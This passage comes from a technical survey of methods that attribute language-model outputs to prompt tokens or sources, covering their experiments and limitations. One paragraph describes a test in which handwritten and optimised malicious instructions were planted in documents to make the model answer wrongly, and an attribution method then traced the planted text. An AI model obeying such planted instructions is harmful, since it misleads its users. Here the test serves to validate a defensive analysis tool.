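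They also compared the method with five others on six of the models, using four measures of how well the scores match the model's behaviour. In most cases it was better than the others or close to them, but seven prompts are too few to rank the methods. The method also takes a lot of computation, because each score requires a sum over the whole vocabulary.

### Scoring the old response or writing a new one

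After changing a prompt, an experimenter can re-score the original response by computing how likely the model now is to write exactly that text, or generate a new response and compare it with the original. Probabilistic Attribution re-scores the original response, even when it came from random sampling.

With re-scoring, the change in the response's log-probability is the sum of the changes for each response token. Each of these compares the token's probability under the two prompts with the original earlier tokens held fixed, so it is a direct effect on that token. But the change in the probability of the complete response is a total effect on the chance of generating that exact wording.

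People often care about the claim a model makes rather than its exact wording. If the model would make the same claim in different words, re-scoring still shows a large drop in the original text's probability. Regeneration can show that the claim survived, but it requires a measure of similarity and, because of sampling noise, either repeated runs or shared noise.

Shilpika and colleagues also replaced each prompt token with its most plausible alternatives, up to a combined probability of 90%, and had the model answer again. Replacing tokens with scores far from zero led to more varied responses. One prompt began with the label "Passage" and contained a question about when the Cassini space probe was launched. A Llama model with 1.2 billion parameters gave a garbled reply, and the second half of "Passage" had a negative score, which means that other tokens would have made that reply more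 likely. Changing the label to "Sentence" led the model to produce a more coherent reply that began by giving the right year, 1997. The score helped identify a token worth changing, but regeneration was needed to show that the change improved the answer.

### ContextCite

When a model answers from a long document, an engineer usually wants to know which passage mattered, not which token. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, divide the document into sources, which are normally sentences, and delete random sets of them. Their method has four steps:

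1. Include or delete each source at random, with equal probability and independently of the others.
2. Compute the probability p of the original response with the shortened document, and convert it to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)).
3. Repeat this for 32 to 256 random sets.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sources were present. The weight of each source is its score.

The fit uses the lasso, which sets most weights to zero. This suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sources. The lasso also keeps the number of runs low. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough for a document of 98 sentences.

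Deleting random sets of sentences reveals dependence that single deletions miss. Suppose that two sentences state the same fact, and that the response has probability 0.9 if at least one of them is present and 0.1 if neither is. Deleting either one alone leaves the probability at 0.9, so single deletions give both a score of zero. If all four combinations of present and absent are equally common, a linear fit without the lasso's penalty gives each sentence a weight of 2.2 in log-odds. The fit is approximate, since it predicts a probability of 0.25 instead of 0.1 when both are missing, but it identifies both sentences as relevant.

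Cohen-Wang and colleagues mention in a footnote that deletion is one design choice and a placeholder is another. Deletion is interventional because the experimenter does not use the remaining text to guess the removed token, but the model may do so. Suppose a different model uses *patient* to infer the profession when *doctor* is missing, and then answers "hospital" with probability 0.82. When both words are missing, the probability is 0.5. Deletion would now produce the same four values of v as the conditional rule, and *patient* would again receive 0.16. This time the credit would be correct, because the model does use *patient* when *doctor* is absent.

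To attribute a single statement in the middle of a response, the method re-scores it by computing its probability given the original query, the shortened document and the response so far. The earlier response text stays fixed, so the score measures a source's direct effect on the statement and leaves out any influence the source had through that text.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, two for answering questions and one for summarising news. One measure was how far the log-probability of a statement fell after deleting the one, three or five highest-scoring sources. The other was how well the scores predicted the ranking of random deletions. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or outperformed the alternatives, which included single deletions, attention and gradients. Both measures, like ContextCite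 itself, use deletion and re-scoring, so the results show that it predicts the effects of such deletions efficiently, but not that a different kind of removal would give the same ranking.

A test with planted causes is more independent. The researchers inserted malicious instructions, some handwritten and some produced by an optimisation program, into documents to make the model respond incorrectly. ContextCite ranked the inserted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. But an instruction that overrides everything else is an unusually strong cause, and weaker influences could be harder to rank.

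A source that the model misread should score highly because it caused the false statement, so a high score doesn't mean that the source supports the statement. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore show the model only the top-scoring sources and ask whether the statement follows from them. Llama-3-8B's answers distinguished its correct responses from its incorrect ones substantially better when it received only these sources than when it received the whole document.

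### JoPA

*JoPA* (Chang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) opens with the prompt "Write a story about the doctor and his patient". Removing only *doctor* or only *patient* barely changes the output, because the model can infer either word from the other. A method that removes one token at a time therefore ranks *his* as the most important word.

Joint Prompt Attribution (JoPA) looks for the k tokens whose joint removal most reduces the probability of the original output. Testing every set would take too long, so JoPA computes a gradient once to estimate which tokens matter and starts with the top k. It then repeatedly proposes swapping a token in the set for one outside it, favouring tokens with large gradients, and keeps the swap if the probability of the original output falls. Like ContextCite, it does not replace removed tokens with likely words, so the result depends on what the model can infer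 from the remaining tokens.

Chang and colleagues tested it on Llama 2 and Vicuna, two models with 7 billion parameters each, using 100 to 120 prompts from each of three datasets. The table shows the probability of the original output after three tokens are removed, as a fraction of its probability with the full prompt. Lower figures mean the removed tokens mattered more.

| Model and type of prompt | Random tokens | Tokens scored one at a time | JoPA |
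|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, instructions | 0.842 | 0.602 | 0.549 |
| Llama 2, technology news | 0.944 | 0.910 | 0.604 |
| Llama 2, counselling | 0.958 | 0.760 | 0.710 |
| Vicuna, instructions | 0.891 | 0.654 | 0.589 |
| Vicuna, technology news | 0.891 | 0.376 | 0.317 |
| Vicuna, counselling | 0.972 | 0.811 | 0.783 |

JoPA did best in every row, but its search minimises the same probability that the table reports. Chang and colleagues also let the models regenerate their outputs without the three tokens and measured how similar in meaning the new text was to the original, on a scale where 1 means the same. This is a better test because the search did not optimise for similarity. With Llama 2, JoPA lowered the similarity by 0.04 to 0.06 more than one-at-a-time scoring. With Vicuna, the difference was 0.01 or less, which is too small to mean much with about 100 prompts per dataset.

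The researchers suggest that Vicuna is worse at inferring missing words. That would fit the example, because if a model can't infer *doctor* from *patient*, removing *doctor* alone already has its full effect and a joint search adds little. JoPA was still much faster, taking about 15 seconds per prompt for Llama 2 compared with roughly 20 to 30 minutes for one-at-a-time scoring.

The user chooses k, and the program always returns exactly k tokens. If only *doctor* mattered and k were 2, the program would also return a second word, which could be any other. Finding out whether two tokens work together requires comparing the effect of removing both with the effect of removing each alone. Chang and colleagues did this for a prompt that contains both "publishing" and "publish". The output changed little when they removed either word alone, but substantially when they removed both.

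## One saliency method and three questions

Gradient-based saliency methods need far fewer runs of the model than ablation when the prompt is long, and they can score the prompt and the generated prefix together. The analyst has to decide whether tokens in that prefix may receive credit. Nguyen argues in *The Attribution Contract* that this decision and four others determine what the scores mean, and shows that a single method can rank the words of a prompt differently for the same reply.

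### Integrated Gradients

A gradient measures how fast an output changes when an input changes slightly. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example in which the gradient is misleading. A function rises steadily from 0 to 1 as its input x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though raising x from 0 to 2 changes the output from 0 to 1.

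Their method, Integrated Gradients, therefore averages the gradients along a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the quantity to explain, xᵢ is one of the inputs, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output. With several inputs, the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, a program computes the gradient at 20 to 300 points on the line.

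A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, its embedding, and the analyst adds the scores of these numbers to get one score per token. The baseline can be an embedding of zeros, as Sundararajan and colleagues suggest, or the embedding of the end-of-sequence token. With either baseline, the scores depend partly on how the model responds to points along the line that don't correspond to real tokens.

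Completeness fixes the total but not how the method divides it among the inputs. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, and the first goes from 0 to 1 while the second goes from 0 to 3. Integrated Gradients gives the first input all the credit, while Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result over the other seems "somewhat subjective". They prove that Integrated Gradients is the only method of its type that satisfies certain axioms, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that such proofs fix the class of methods and the path in advance.

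### Five choices

Nguyen calls the full specification of an attribution claim its contract. It has five parts, whose initials spell SCOPE:

- **Score:** the quantity that the method divides among the features, such as a log-probability.
- **Conditioning:** what the analyst holds fixed. A fixed token keeps its actual value while the other tokens move along the line from the baseline.
- **Output:** the token or stretch of text to explain.
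- **Process:** how the model generates text. Ordinary language models write from left to right, while diffusion language models refine a text in stages and need contracts of their own.
- **Eligible features:** the tokens that may receive credit.

Nguyen's example is a model that translates "The dog is black" into French as *Le chien est noir*. Nguyen defines three settings for models that generate text from left to right.

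| Setting | Score | Held fixed | Eligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local next-token | log p(*noir*, given the prompt and *Le chien est*) | Nothing | Prompt and prefix |
| Prompt-conditioned | log p(*noir*, given the prompt and *Le chien est*) | *Le chien est* | Prompt |
| Span-level | log p(*Le chien est noir*, given the prompt) | The whole reply | Prompt |

In the local setting, most of the credit for *noir* goes to *Le chien est*, because those words greatly limit what can come next. In the prompt-conditioned setting, most of it goes to *black*. The two sets of scores can both be right because they are answers to different questions.

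### What holding the prefix fixed changes

Nguyen measured the difference with OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, of which about 1 billion are active for any one token. The model answered 120 prompts from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, in up to 16 tokens each. In the local setting, the attribution was distributed as follows:

| Part of the input | Share of the attribution |
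|---|---|
| Template tokens | 36% |
| Prefix | 29% |
| Question | 25% |
| System prompt | 10% |

Template tokens, the markers that the chat format adds around the system prompt and each turn, received the largest share even though they have no content of their own. This is a reason not to treat the share for a part of the input as a measure of how much information that part supplied.

Nguyen then held the prefix fixed, and the ranking of the prompt tokens changed considerably. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.63. The overlap between the five highest-scoring prompt tokens in each setting was 0.56, where 1 would mean the same five tokens.

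Nguyen describes the credit that would have gone to the prefix as being distributed among the prompt tokens instead. A proportional split would keep those tokens in the same order, but their order changes because the method computes different gradients. In the local setting, the prefix also starts at the baseline, so many of the gradients are computed with the prefix mostly absent. With the prefix fixed, every gradient is computed as the model continues *Le chien est*. Scoring everything and then discarding the prefix's scores, a common practice that Walker and Ewetz criticise, therefore doesn't give the prompt-conditioned result.

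The test covered short answers from one fairly small model, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. The prompt's share can also change during a reply. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) removed units of text, such as sentences, one at a time from prompts and chains of thought and measured how the log-probability of each later unit changed. The average influence of a prompt unit, relative to that of all earlier units, was high at the start of the reasoning, fell gradually, and rose again in the middle or later part. They suggest that the models were returning to the question to check an answer, but have not yet tested this.

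### The settings as causal effects

Nguyen doesn't classify the three settings as direct or total effects, so the translation that follows is an interpretation. The refund model with interaction makes it easy to check. In that model, "refund" follows "Unfortunately" with probability 0.9 after a complaint, and the other three probabilities are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. If X (the prompt) and Y₁ (the opening) can take any value between 0 and 1, the probability of "refund" is

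F = 0.1 + 0.4X + 0.2Y₁ + 0.2XY₁

For example, a model might answer a complaint with a reply that begins with "Unfortunately". The baseline replaces the complaint with a neutral note and "Unfortunately" with another opening. For simplicity, the score here is the probability instead of its logarithm.

| Setting | Credit to the prompt | Credit to the opening | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local next-token | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
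| Prompt-conditioned | 0.6 | Not eligible | 0.6 |

The 0.6 is the prompt's controlled direct effect when the opening is "Unfortunately". In the local setting, Integrated Gradients divides the interaction of 0.2 equally between the prompt and the opening. Holding the opening fixed assigns the whole interaction to the prompt. The opening's remaining 0.2 of credit disappears because the opening no longer changes.

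In a real model, the method measures only something like a direct effect, because it holds the prefix fixed. It compares the actual prompt with one made of blank embeddings, which nobody would send. The scores add up to the effect of blanking all the eligible tokens together, but one token's score is generally not the effect of changing that token alone.

Neither calculation gives the prompt's total effect in this example, 0.68, because neither lets the opening change with the prompt. The span-level setting comes closer, since its score includes the probability of the opening. "Unfortunately" followed by "refund" has probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 after a complaint and 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 after a neutral note, so a complaint makes this exact reply 12 times as likely. But the probability of "refund" across all openings rises only about sixfold, from 0.14 to 0.82.

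Nguyen argues that in the span-level setting the prompt's influence propagates through the reply, because a prompt token can affect earlier reply tokens, which in turn affect later ones. The score captures only part of this influence, because re-scoring keeps the original earlier tokens fixed. It can show that a different prompt would have made "Unfortunately" less likely, but not what the model would have written after a different opening. None of the three settings therefore measures the prompt's total effect on a later token, which would require regenerating the reply. Nguyen states that an evaluation that regenerated the text would test a different contract.

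### The self-attribution fallacy

Suppose the practitioner with the false summary applies Integrated Gradients to a name that doesn't appear in the source document. The input is the document and the summary so far. The method assigns most of the credit to the words just before the name and very little to the document. The practitioner concludes that the document did not cause the error and that the model produced it from the words it had already generated.

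Nguyen calls this the self-attribution fallacy, which means treating credit given to the prefix as the answer to a question about the prompt. The scores correctly show which tokens made the name predictable at that point, but the practitioner wanted to know which parts of the document explain the false statement. Nguyen's remedy is to make only the document eligible for credit, hold the summary fixed up to the false statement, and use the log-probability of the whole statement as the score.

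This answers a better question, but it can still miss the document's role. For example, a document might praise a building's design without naming the architect, leading the model to write "designed by" and then invent a name. Once "designed by" is fixed, some name has to follow, so the praise may get little credit for the invented one. If the practitioner deleted the praise and generated a new summary, the model might not mention an architect. To find out whether editing the document would prevent the error, the practitioner has to edit it and regenerate the summary several times.

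The remedy can also cause the opposite mistake. When only the document can receive credit, it receives all of it, however much the error depended on the prefix the model had generated. The scores can rank passages of the document, but they can't show that the document mattered more than the prefix.

### Adding up paths through the prefix

Walker and Ewetz try to recover the prompt's indirect influence without regenerating anything. Their method, CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations), gives credit to the prefix and then passes it back to the prompt. It can use any base method that scores earlier tokens, including Integrated Gradients, and it has three steps:

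1. For each generated token, the base method scores every earlier token of the prompt and the prefix.
2. The program sets negative scores to zero and divides the others by their sum. Each generated token's incoming weights then add up to 1.
3. It multiplies the weights along every path from a prompt token to the output, and adds up the results for all the paths.

If A is the table of weights, with a row for each receiving token and a column for each source, then the table of summed influences is

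Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. A contains the direct links, A² the paths with two links, and so on. The series ends because influence only runs forward in the text.

The original refund model, without the interaction, is a graph with three tokens. Only the prompt precedes the opening, so the link between them has a weight of 1. For the second generated token, Integrated Gradients assigns 0.4 to the prompt and 0.2 to the opening. Dividing each by their sum gives weights of 2/3 and 1/3. The direct path from the prompt contributes 2/3 and the path through the opening contributes 1 × 1/3, so the prompt's summed influence is 1.

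The method can change the order of two prompt sentences. Suppose a prompt contains "Anna has 6 apples and 7 pears. Ben has twice as much fruit." The model writes "6 + 7 = 13" and then "Ben has 26". The table gives made-up weights for the two generated sentences.

| Receiving sentence | From Anna's fruit | From Ben's share | From "6 + 7 = 13" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "6 + 7 = 13" | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |
| "Ben has 26" | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

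If we count only direct links, the sentence about Ben matters three times as much to the answer as the sentence about Anna. The path sums are 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64 for the sentence about Anna and 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36 for the sentence about Ben. The path sums seem more sensible, because the answer depends on Anna's numbers through the first calculation.

*Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar sum to models that reason about images, with an extra factor for each link to adjust the weight of long paths. In one example, an officer's cap is important evidence for the answer. The part of the image showing the cap ranks 164th out of 176 by direct influence, 51st by its single strongest path, and 2nd when all paths are summed.

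### How well CAGE does

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five base methods on four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. The tasks were repeating facts from a list, solving mathematics problems, and answering questions that combine several facts (MorehopQA). In the main test, they blanked out prompt sentences one after another, starting with the highest-scoring, and measured how quickly the probability of the original output fell. CAGE did better than adding up the prompt's direct scores in all 120 comparisons, with average gains of 11% to 16%.

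Another test used mathematics problems with irrelevant sentences added. It counted how many of the original sentences received 0.5 to 1.5 times an equal share of the credit. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons, and its average gain was 40%. The table lists Qwen 3 8B's direct scores first and its CAGE scores second.

| Base method | Deletion, MorehopQA (lower is better) | Deletion, mathematics (lower is better) | Coverage, mathematics (higher is better) |
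|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.395 → 0.361 | 0.204 → 0.196 | 0.582 → 0.580 |
| Integrated Gradients × attention | 0.383 → 0.369 | 0.223 → 0.218 | 0.406 → 0.399 |
| Ablation, change in distribution | 0.249 → 0.236 | 0.161 → 0.158 | 0.423 → 0.446 |
| Replacement by another model's guesses | 0.307 → 0.233 | 0.202 → 0.149 | 0.250 → 0.436 |
| Ablation, drop in log-probability | 0.305 → 0.230 | 0.195 → 0.154 | 0.230 → 0.425 |

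The gains are consistent, but their size depends heavily on the base method. With this model, they are small for Integrated Gradients and much larger for two of the three methods that alter the text. Methods that spread credit evenly also tend to score better on the coverage test, and passing credit back through several generated sentences tends to spread it.

Walker and Ewetz conclude that CAGE better captures the model's causal reasoning. The deletion test can't establish this because it re-scores the original output. The generated sentences stay fixed when a prompt sentence is deleted, so the test can't measure how the deletion would affect later sentences by changing earlier ones. It does show that CAGE's rankings better predict which deletions will make the original text unlikely.

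### When a path sum is a causal effect

Summing over paths can give an exact total effect. In the original refund model, a complaint raises the probability of "Unfortunately" by 0.6, "Unfortunately" raises the probability of "refund" by 0.2, and the prompt's direct effect on "refund" is 0.4. The path sum is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52, the correct total. CAGE gave 1 for the same graph because it replaced these effects with shares.

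Because CAGE divides influence into shares, the prompt tokens' influences on any generated token always add up to 1. Suppose a complaint raised the probability of "Unfortunately" by only 0.01, so that the opening depended almost entirely on sampling noise. The true total effect would fall to 0.402, but the prompt would still be the opening's only source in the graph, so its tokens' influences would still add up to 1. CAGE can therefore rank prompt tokens, but it can't measure how much of an output came from the prompt.

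Setting negative scores to zero also loses information. If a prompt sentence makes the model less likely to write a remark, and that remark makes the answer less likely, the sentence supports the answer. Multiplying the two negative effects would show this, but CAGE has already removed both. Walker and Ewetz explain that negative values made the sums unstable in their trials, with flipped signs and very large magnitudes. In a check on 100 MorehopQA questions with Qwen 3 8B, normalised weights did clearly better than raw scores when the base method was ablation. With Integrated Gradients multiplied by attention, a version that removed negative scores but skipped the division did slightly better than the full method (0.346 compared with 0.351, where lower is better). The paper nevertheless reports that relaxing either rule consistently made results worse.

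*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the signs of the scores. It runs the model on the original prompt and on a copy with the chosen tokens masked, holding the response fixed, and traces the difference in the response's log-probability back through each operation in the network. The tokens' scores add up to this difference, so their total is a real effect of masking. The individual scores depend on a convention, because when two quantities that are multiplied together both change, part of the change in their product comes from neither alone, and DeltaTrace splits that part equally between them. On Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace had the best score on one deletion measure in 10 of 13 tasks. It doesn't measure mediation through new text either, because the response stays fixed.

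Interaction can also make a path sum wrong when all its links are genuine effects. In the version of the refund model with interaction, if we start from a complaint answered with "Unfortunately" and change one thing at a time, the prompt's direct effect is 0.6 and the opening's effect is 0.4. The prompt's effect on the opening is 0.6, so the path sum is 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.84. Starting from a neutral note with another opening gives 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52. The true total effect is 0.68. Walker and Ewetz acknowledge that CAGE assumes influence adds up linearly and say they don't mean to reproduce the network's full behaviour.

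The links must also be in compatible units. Wei and colleagues build a structural causal model whose links come from real interventions. For each unit of output, they fit a linear equation that predicts its log-probability from which earlier units are present. Multiplying two of these links would not give a mediated effect, because the first measures a change in a sentence's log-probability and the second measures the effect of including that sentence. Suppose that removing a prompt sentence lowers the log-probability of a reasoning step by 2. If the step had a probability of 0.9, it falls to about 0.12, and the model will usually write something else. If it had a probability of 0.001, as a particular wording easily might, the model would almost certainly have written something else anyway.

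Even if the scores were converted to probabilities, the second link would still compare the step with a gap in the text. When the prompt changes, the model writes another step rather than leaving a gap, and that step may lead to the same answer. A mediated effect depends on these alternative steps, so measuring it requires having the model write them.

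## Saliency scores tested against a known cause

Practitioners often use saliency scores because they need only one run or a few, while having a model write out the alternatives takes many. An experimenter can test a score by planting the cause of an output and checking whether the score identifies it. Widely used methods have done badly in such tests, and a common explanation is that their scores are merely correlational. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of both attention weights and gradients in *CausalPrune*, but the two have different weaknesses.

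### Attention, gradients and ablation

A transformer computes attention weights for every prediction, using several attention heads in each layer. For each token, a head compares the token with the text before it, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to average information from the earlier tokens. Reading these weights changes nothing in the model, so they show how the head mixed its inputs but not how the output would differ with another mixture. A head can give a token a weight of 0.9 and still get almost nothing from it if the information stored for that token is close to zero.

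A gradient measures the causal effect of a very small change in one input while the others stay fixed. It therefore misleads where the output has levelled off, as in Sundararajan and colleagues' example. Smooth curves can have the same problem. If the output is σ(10x), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability, the gradient at x = 1 is about 0.0005, yet setting x to 0 lowers the output from nearly 1 to 0.5.

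The failure depends partly on the quantity being explained. The log-odds of this output are 10x, so their gradient is 10 everywhere and correctly predicts the effect of setting x to 0. The gradient of the log-probability still fails, because the log-probability also flattens out near a probability of 1.

An ablation measures the effect of a finite change directly, so its result is correct for that change. Its weakness is that the result depends on the replacement chosen. Each of the three signals describes one run of the model or a change to that run, not a correlation across different texts.

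### A password in irrelevant text

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, adapted a test of whether models can find a fact in a long document. Each prompt contains general instructions, a long irrelevant passage, a sentence planted somewhere in that passage, and a question about the sentence. In the main example, the sentence gives "Yin" as the password to a place called Hagazin, and the question asks for the password. After checking that the model answered correctly, the researchers used each saliency method to score every prompt token for its influence on the answer.

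Their measure, the hit ratio, is the share of the total score that goes to the instructions, the planted sentence and the question. They tested seven existing methods:

- **GradNorm** uses the size of the gradient.
- **Input × Grad** multiplies the gradient by the token's embedding.
- **Attention rollout** multiplies the attention weights of successive layers.
- **TokenSHAP** estimates Shapley values from random subsets of the tokens.
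- **TDD** converts hidden states into distributions over the vocabulary and tracks how they shift.
- **AtMan** changes the attention to a token and measures the effect on the output.
- **AT2** combines the weights of different attention heads, using coefficients learned from ablations.

The table gives results for Llama 2 7B, averaged over different positions of the planted sentence. It omits rollout, for which Zhang and colleagues provide only a chart, and includes their own method, Attention Bias Optimization (ABO). The last two columns, calculated from the hit ratios, show how many times higher the average relevant token scored than the average distractor token.

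| Method | Hit ratio, 1,000 tokens | Hit ratio, 4,000 tokens | Relative score, 1,000 tokens | Relative score, 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same score for every token | 7.5% | 1.9% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| GradNorm | 11.5% | 2.3% | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Input × Grad | 12.2% | 1.7% | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| TDD | 15.6% | 3.4% | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| TokenSHAP | 17.7% | 5.2% | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| AtMan | 19.9% | 4.3% | 3.1 | 2.4 |
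| AT2 | 21.2% | 6.6% | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| ABO | 41.8% | 18.8% | 8.8 | 12.1 |

At 1,000 tokens, every existing method assigned more than three-quarters of its total score to irrelevant text. With Mistral 7B and 10,000 tokens, the share was over 94%. Much of the misplaced score fell on punctuation and common words such as "the" and "of". Zhang and colleagues conclude that existing methods treat the structure of attention as causal influence, and that longer prompts make this error worse.

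The second conclusion is only partly right. The prompts contain about 75 relevant tokens at either length, so the longer prompts spread the score over more distractors. If AT2's relevant tokens had kept scoring 3.3 times as high as the distractors, its hit ratio would still have fallen from 21% to 6%. It fell to 6.6%, so the method became slightly better at distinguishing relevant tokens from distractors. The two gradient methods did deteriorate, and at 4,000 tokens Input × Grad was worse than giving every token the same score.

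### Whether the planted sentence is a fair ground truth

The hit ratio assumes that the distractors have no effect on the answer. Zhang and colleagues infer this from the design of the prompt and do not report deleting distractors to check it. Some of their results count against it. AtMan intervenes on the attention to each token, so a token that had no effect under this intervention should score zero, but about 80% of AtMan's total score at 1,000 tokens went to distractors. Sampling error could explain TokenSHAP's scores for distractors, but it is a less plausible explanation for AtMan's.

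Irrelevant text can affect an answer because tokens compete for attention. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.9 to "the", which carries no information, and 0.1 to "Yin", which carries 5 units of evidence for the answer. The head passes on 0.5 units. If an experimenter blocks "the", all the weight moves to "Yin" and the head passes on 5 units. Replacing "the" with another uninformative word that attracts the same attention would change nothing. So whether "the" has an effect depends on the intervention, and a method that gives it some credit isn't necessarily wrong.

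A position can also get a high score for reasons unrelated to the token there. By the later layers, the hidden state at a full stop may contain information from the sentence before it. An attention head that reads the password from the full stop after the planted sentence would give that full stop a high attention weight, although the information came from "Yin".

The measure is also lenient because it counts every token of the instructions as a cause, including advice about keeping answers short that probably has little influence on the word "Yin". A method that gave its whole score to the instructions and none to the password would have a perfect hit ratio. The test covers only the copying of a single fact, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it needs extending to reasoning and dialogue.

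Experimenters could establish the ground truth with a few more runs. Changing "Yin" to another invented word should change the answer, and replacing the distractors with different irrelevant text should leave the original answer's probability almost unchanged. If replacing a distractor did change that probability, the distractor would be a weak cause, and giving it a saliency score would not be an error.

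### Attention Bias Optimization

ABO began with a prompt that gave three contradictory passwords, "Yin", "Vin" and "Kin". The model tended to choose "Yin", the first. Zhang and colleagues then added a growing positive number, or bias, to the attention scores of the second sentence before the model turned them into weights. The probability of "Vin" rose from about 14% to about 40% and overtook that of "Yin". This intervention shows that attention to the sentence affects the answer.

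To score a prompt, ABO gives each input token a bias αᵢ, which is the same in every head and layer, and searches for the biases that minimise

−log p(y | x, α) + λ Σᵢ σ(αᵢ)

Here x is the prompt, y is the output token to explain, and p is the model's probability after adding the biases. The first term rewards biases that make y more likely. The second is a penalty meant to keep most biases low, with λ between 0.1 and 1. The search starts from random values and takes 50 to 200 steps. The final biases are the saliency scores.

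ABO had the highest hit ratio with all three models tested and at every length. But its scores depend on where the search starts and stops, not only on the formula. Attention weights depend only on differences between tokens, so subtracting the same number from every bias reduces the penalty without changing the model's output, and the search can always improve the total this way. Zhang and colleagues report that results vary between runs, which they attribute to the complicated shape of the function being minimised.

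The learned bias also differs from the influence a token had, because it shows where extra attention would make the output more likely. A token that already receives enough attention may get a low bias, and one that receives too little may get a high bias.

Their experiment on correcting mistakes relies on this difference. In one mathematics problem, a quarter of the *remaining* students in a dance class take jazz, but the model calculated a quarter of all the students. A positive bias on "remaining" led it to the right answer. The researchers chose such words by hand in 50 problems the model had got wrong, and report that it then answered 45 correctly.

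That figure deserves some caution, because two of the five additional examples end with a wrong answer labelled as correct. In one, an employee earns 600 a month and gets a yearly rise of 10% of her initial salary. After three rises she earns 9,360 a year, but the supposedly corrected answer is 10,541.52. The experiment also has no comparison with biases on other words or with rerunning the model.

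### Attention weights trained on ablations

AT2 comes from *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, which starts from the observation that attention heads have different functions. Some copy information from the context, and the average over all heads can hide their contribution. AT2 gives each head a coefficient θ and scores a source, such as a token or sentence, by

score(source) = Σ θ(layer, head) × attention(layer, head, source)

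where the attention is averaged over the tokens of the output being explained. To learn the coefficients, the program takes 2,000 training examples and makes 32 random ablations of each, blocking attention to about half of the sources. It then adjusts the coefficients until sums of scores predict how the log-odds of the original output change. For a new text, it only has to combine the attention weights.

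The score predicts a causal effect by combining observed attention weights with coefficients learned from interventions. It is useful to the extent that the relation between attention and the effects of ablation holds for new texts. In tests on context and on chains of thought, AT2 performed about as well as fitting a separate model to many ablations of each text, even with Phi-3.5-mini, for which average attention was very inaccurate. Coefficients learned from a general dataset worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

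This success is compatible with AT2's low hit ratio in the password test. AT2 is trained to produce scores that correlate with the effects of ablations, which doesn't require the scores of unimportant tokens to be exactly zero. With nearly 4,000 distractors, their tiny scores can add up to most of the total even if the planted sentence ranks first.

### Derivatives beyond the ordinary gradient

Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, use the Jacobian, the table of gradients of each number in the final hidden state with respect to each number in the input. It describes how small changes to the input tokens move the hidden state from which the model computes its prediction. They define three scores:

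- **Semantic Scope** measures sensitivity of a chosen token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability.
- **Fisher Scope** measures sensitivity of the whole next-token distribution.
- **Temperature Scope** measures sensitivity of the model's confidence.

The three can disagree without any of them being wrong. An input token that moves probability from one rival answer to another may have a large effect on the distribution but none on the logit of the chosen answer. Measuring a logit avoids the flattening in the σ(10x) example, where the logit is 10x, but not flattening earlier in the network.

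In one case study, the scores provided a useful lead by pointing to implicit political biases. Replacing the words in question and rerunning the model would show whether they affect its output as the scores suggest.

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, argue that gradients miss influences that appear only with larger changes. Their score for the influence of token i on the next token combines three quantities:

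score(i) = Mᵢ × (0.5 Sᵢ + 0.5 Iᵢ)

Mᵢ follows attention from token i to the position being predicted and accounts for how much information each head carries. Sᵢ comes from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Iᵢ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token distributions before and after masking token i.

Second derivatives help when a function is flat at one point but curves nearby. They help much less on a long flat stretch. In the σ(10x) example, the first and second derivatives at x = 1 together predict that setting x to 0 will lower the log-probability by about 0.003, but the actual drop is 0.69. Pramanik and colleagues illustrate their argument with a similar function in its flat region, where the second derivative is also close to zero. In such cases, only Iᵢ can detect the influence, because it is measured by ablation. But multiplying by Mᵢ can still produce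 a low score if little attention flows from the token.

Pramanik and colleagues report that HETA did better than nine other methods. For one of their measures, they perturb the input according to the scores and record how the output distribution changes. HETA scored 10.3 on this measure and the next best method 2.05, with the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J on a test of long-range dependencies. The difference is large, but HETA has an advantage on this kind of measure because its scores include the effect of masking.

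They also built a planted-cause test of 2,000 texts, each containing part of a story, a scientific passage and a question about the science. The test scales the scores to add up to 1, then subtracts the story's score from the evidence's score. HETA's scores can't be negative, so its result can't exceed 1, but the reported values are between 4.25 and 5.10. These figures can't be on the scale the paper defines, so they are hard to interpret.

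### Subtracting a backdoor correction

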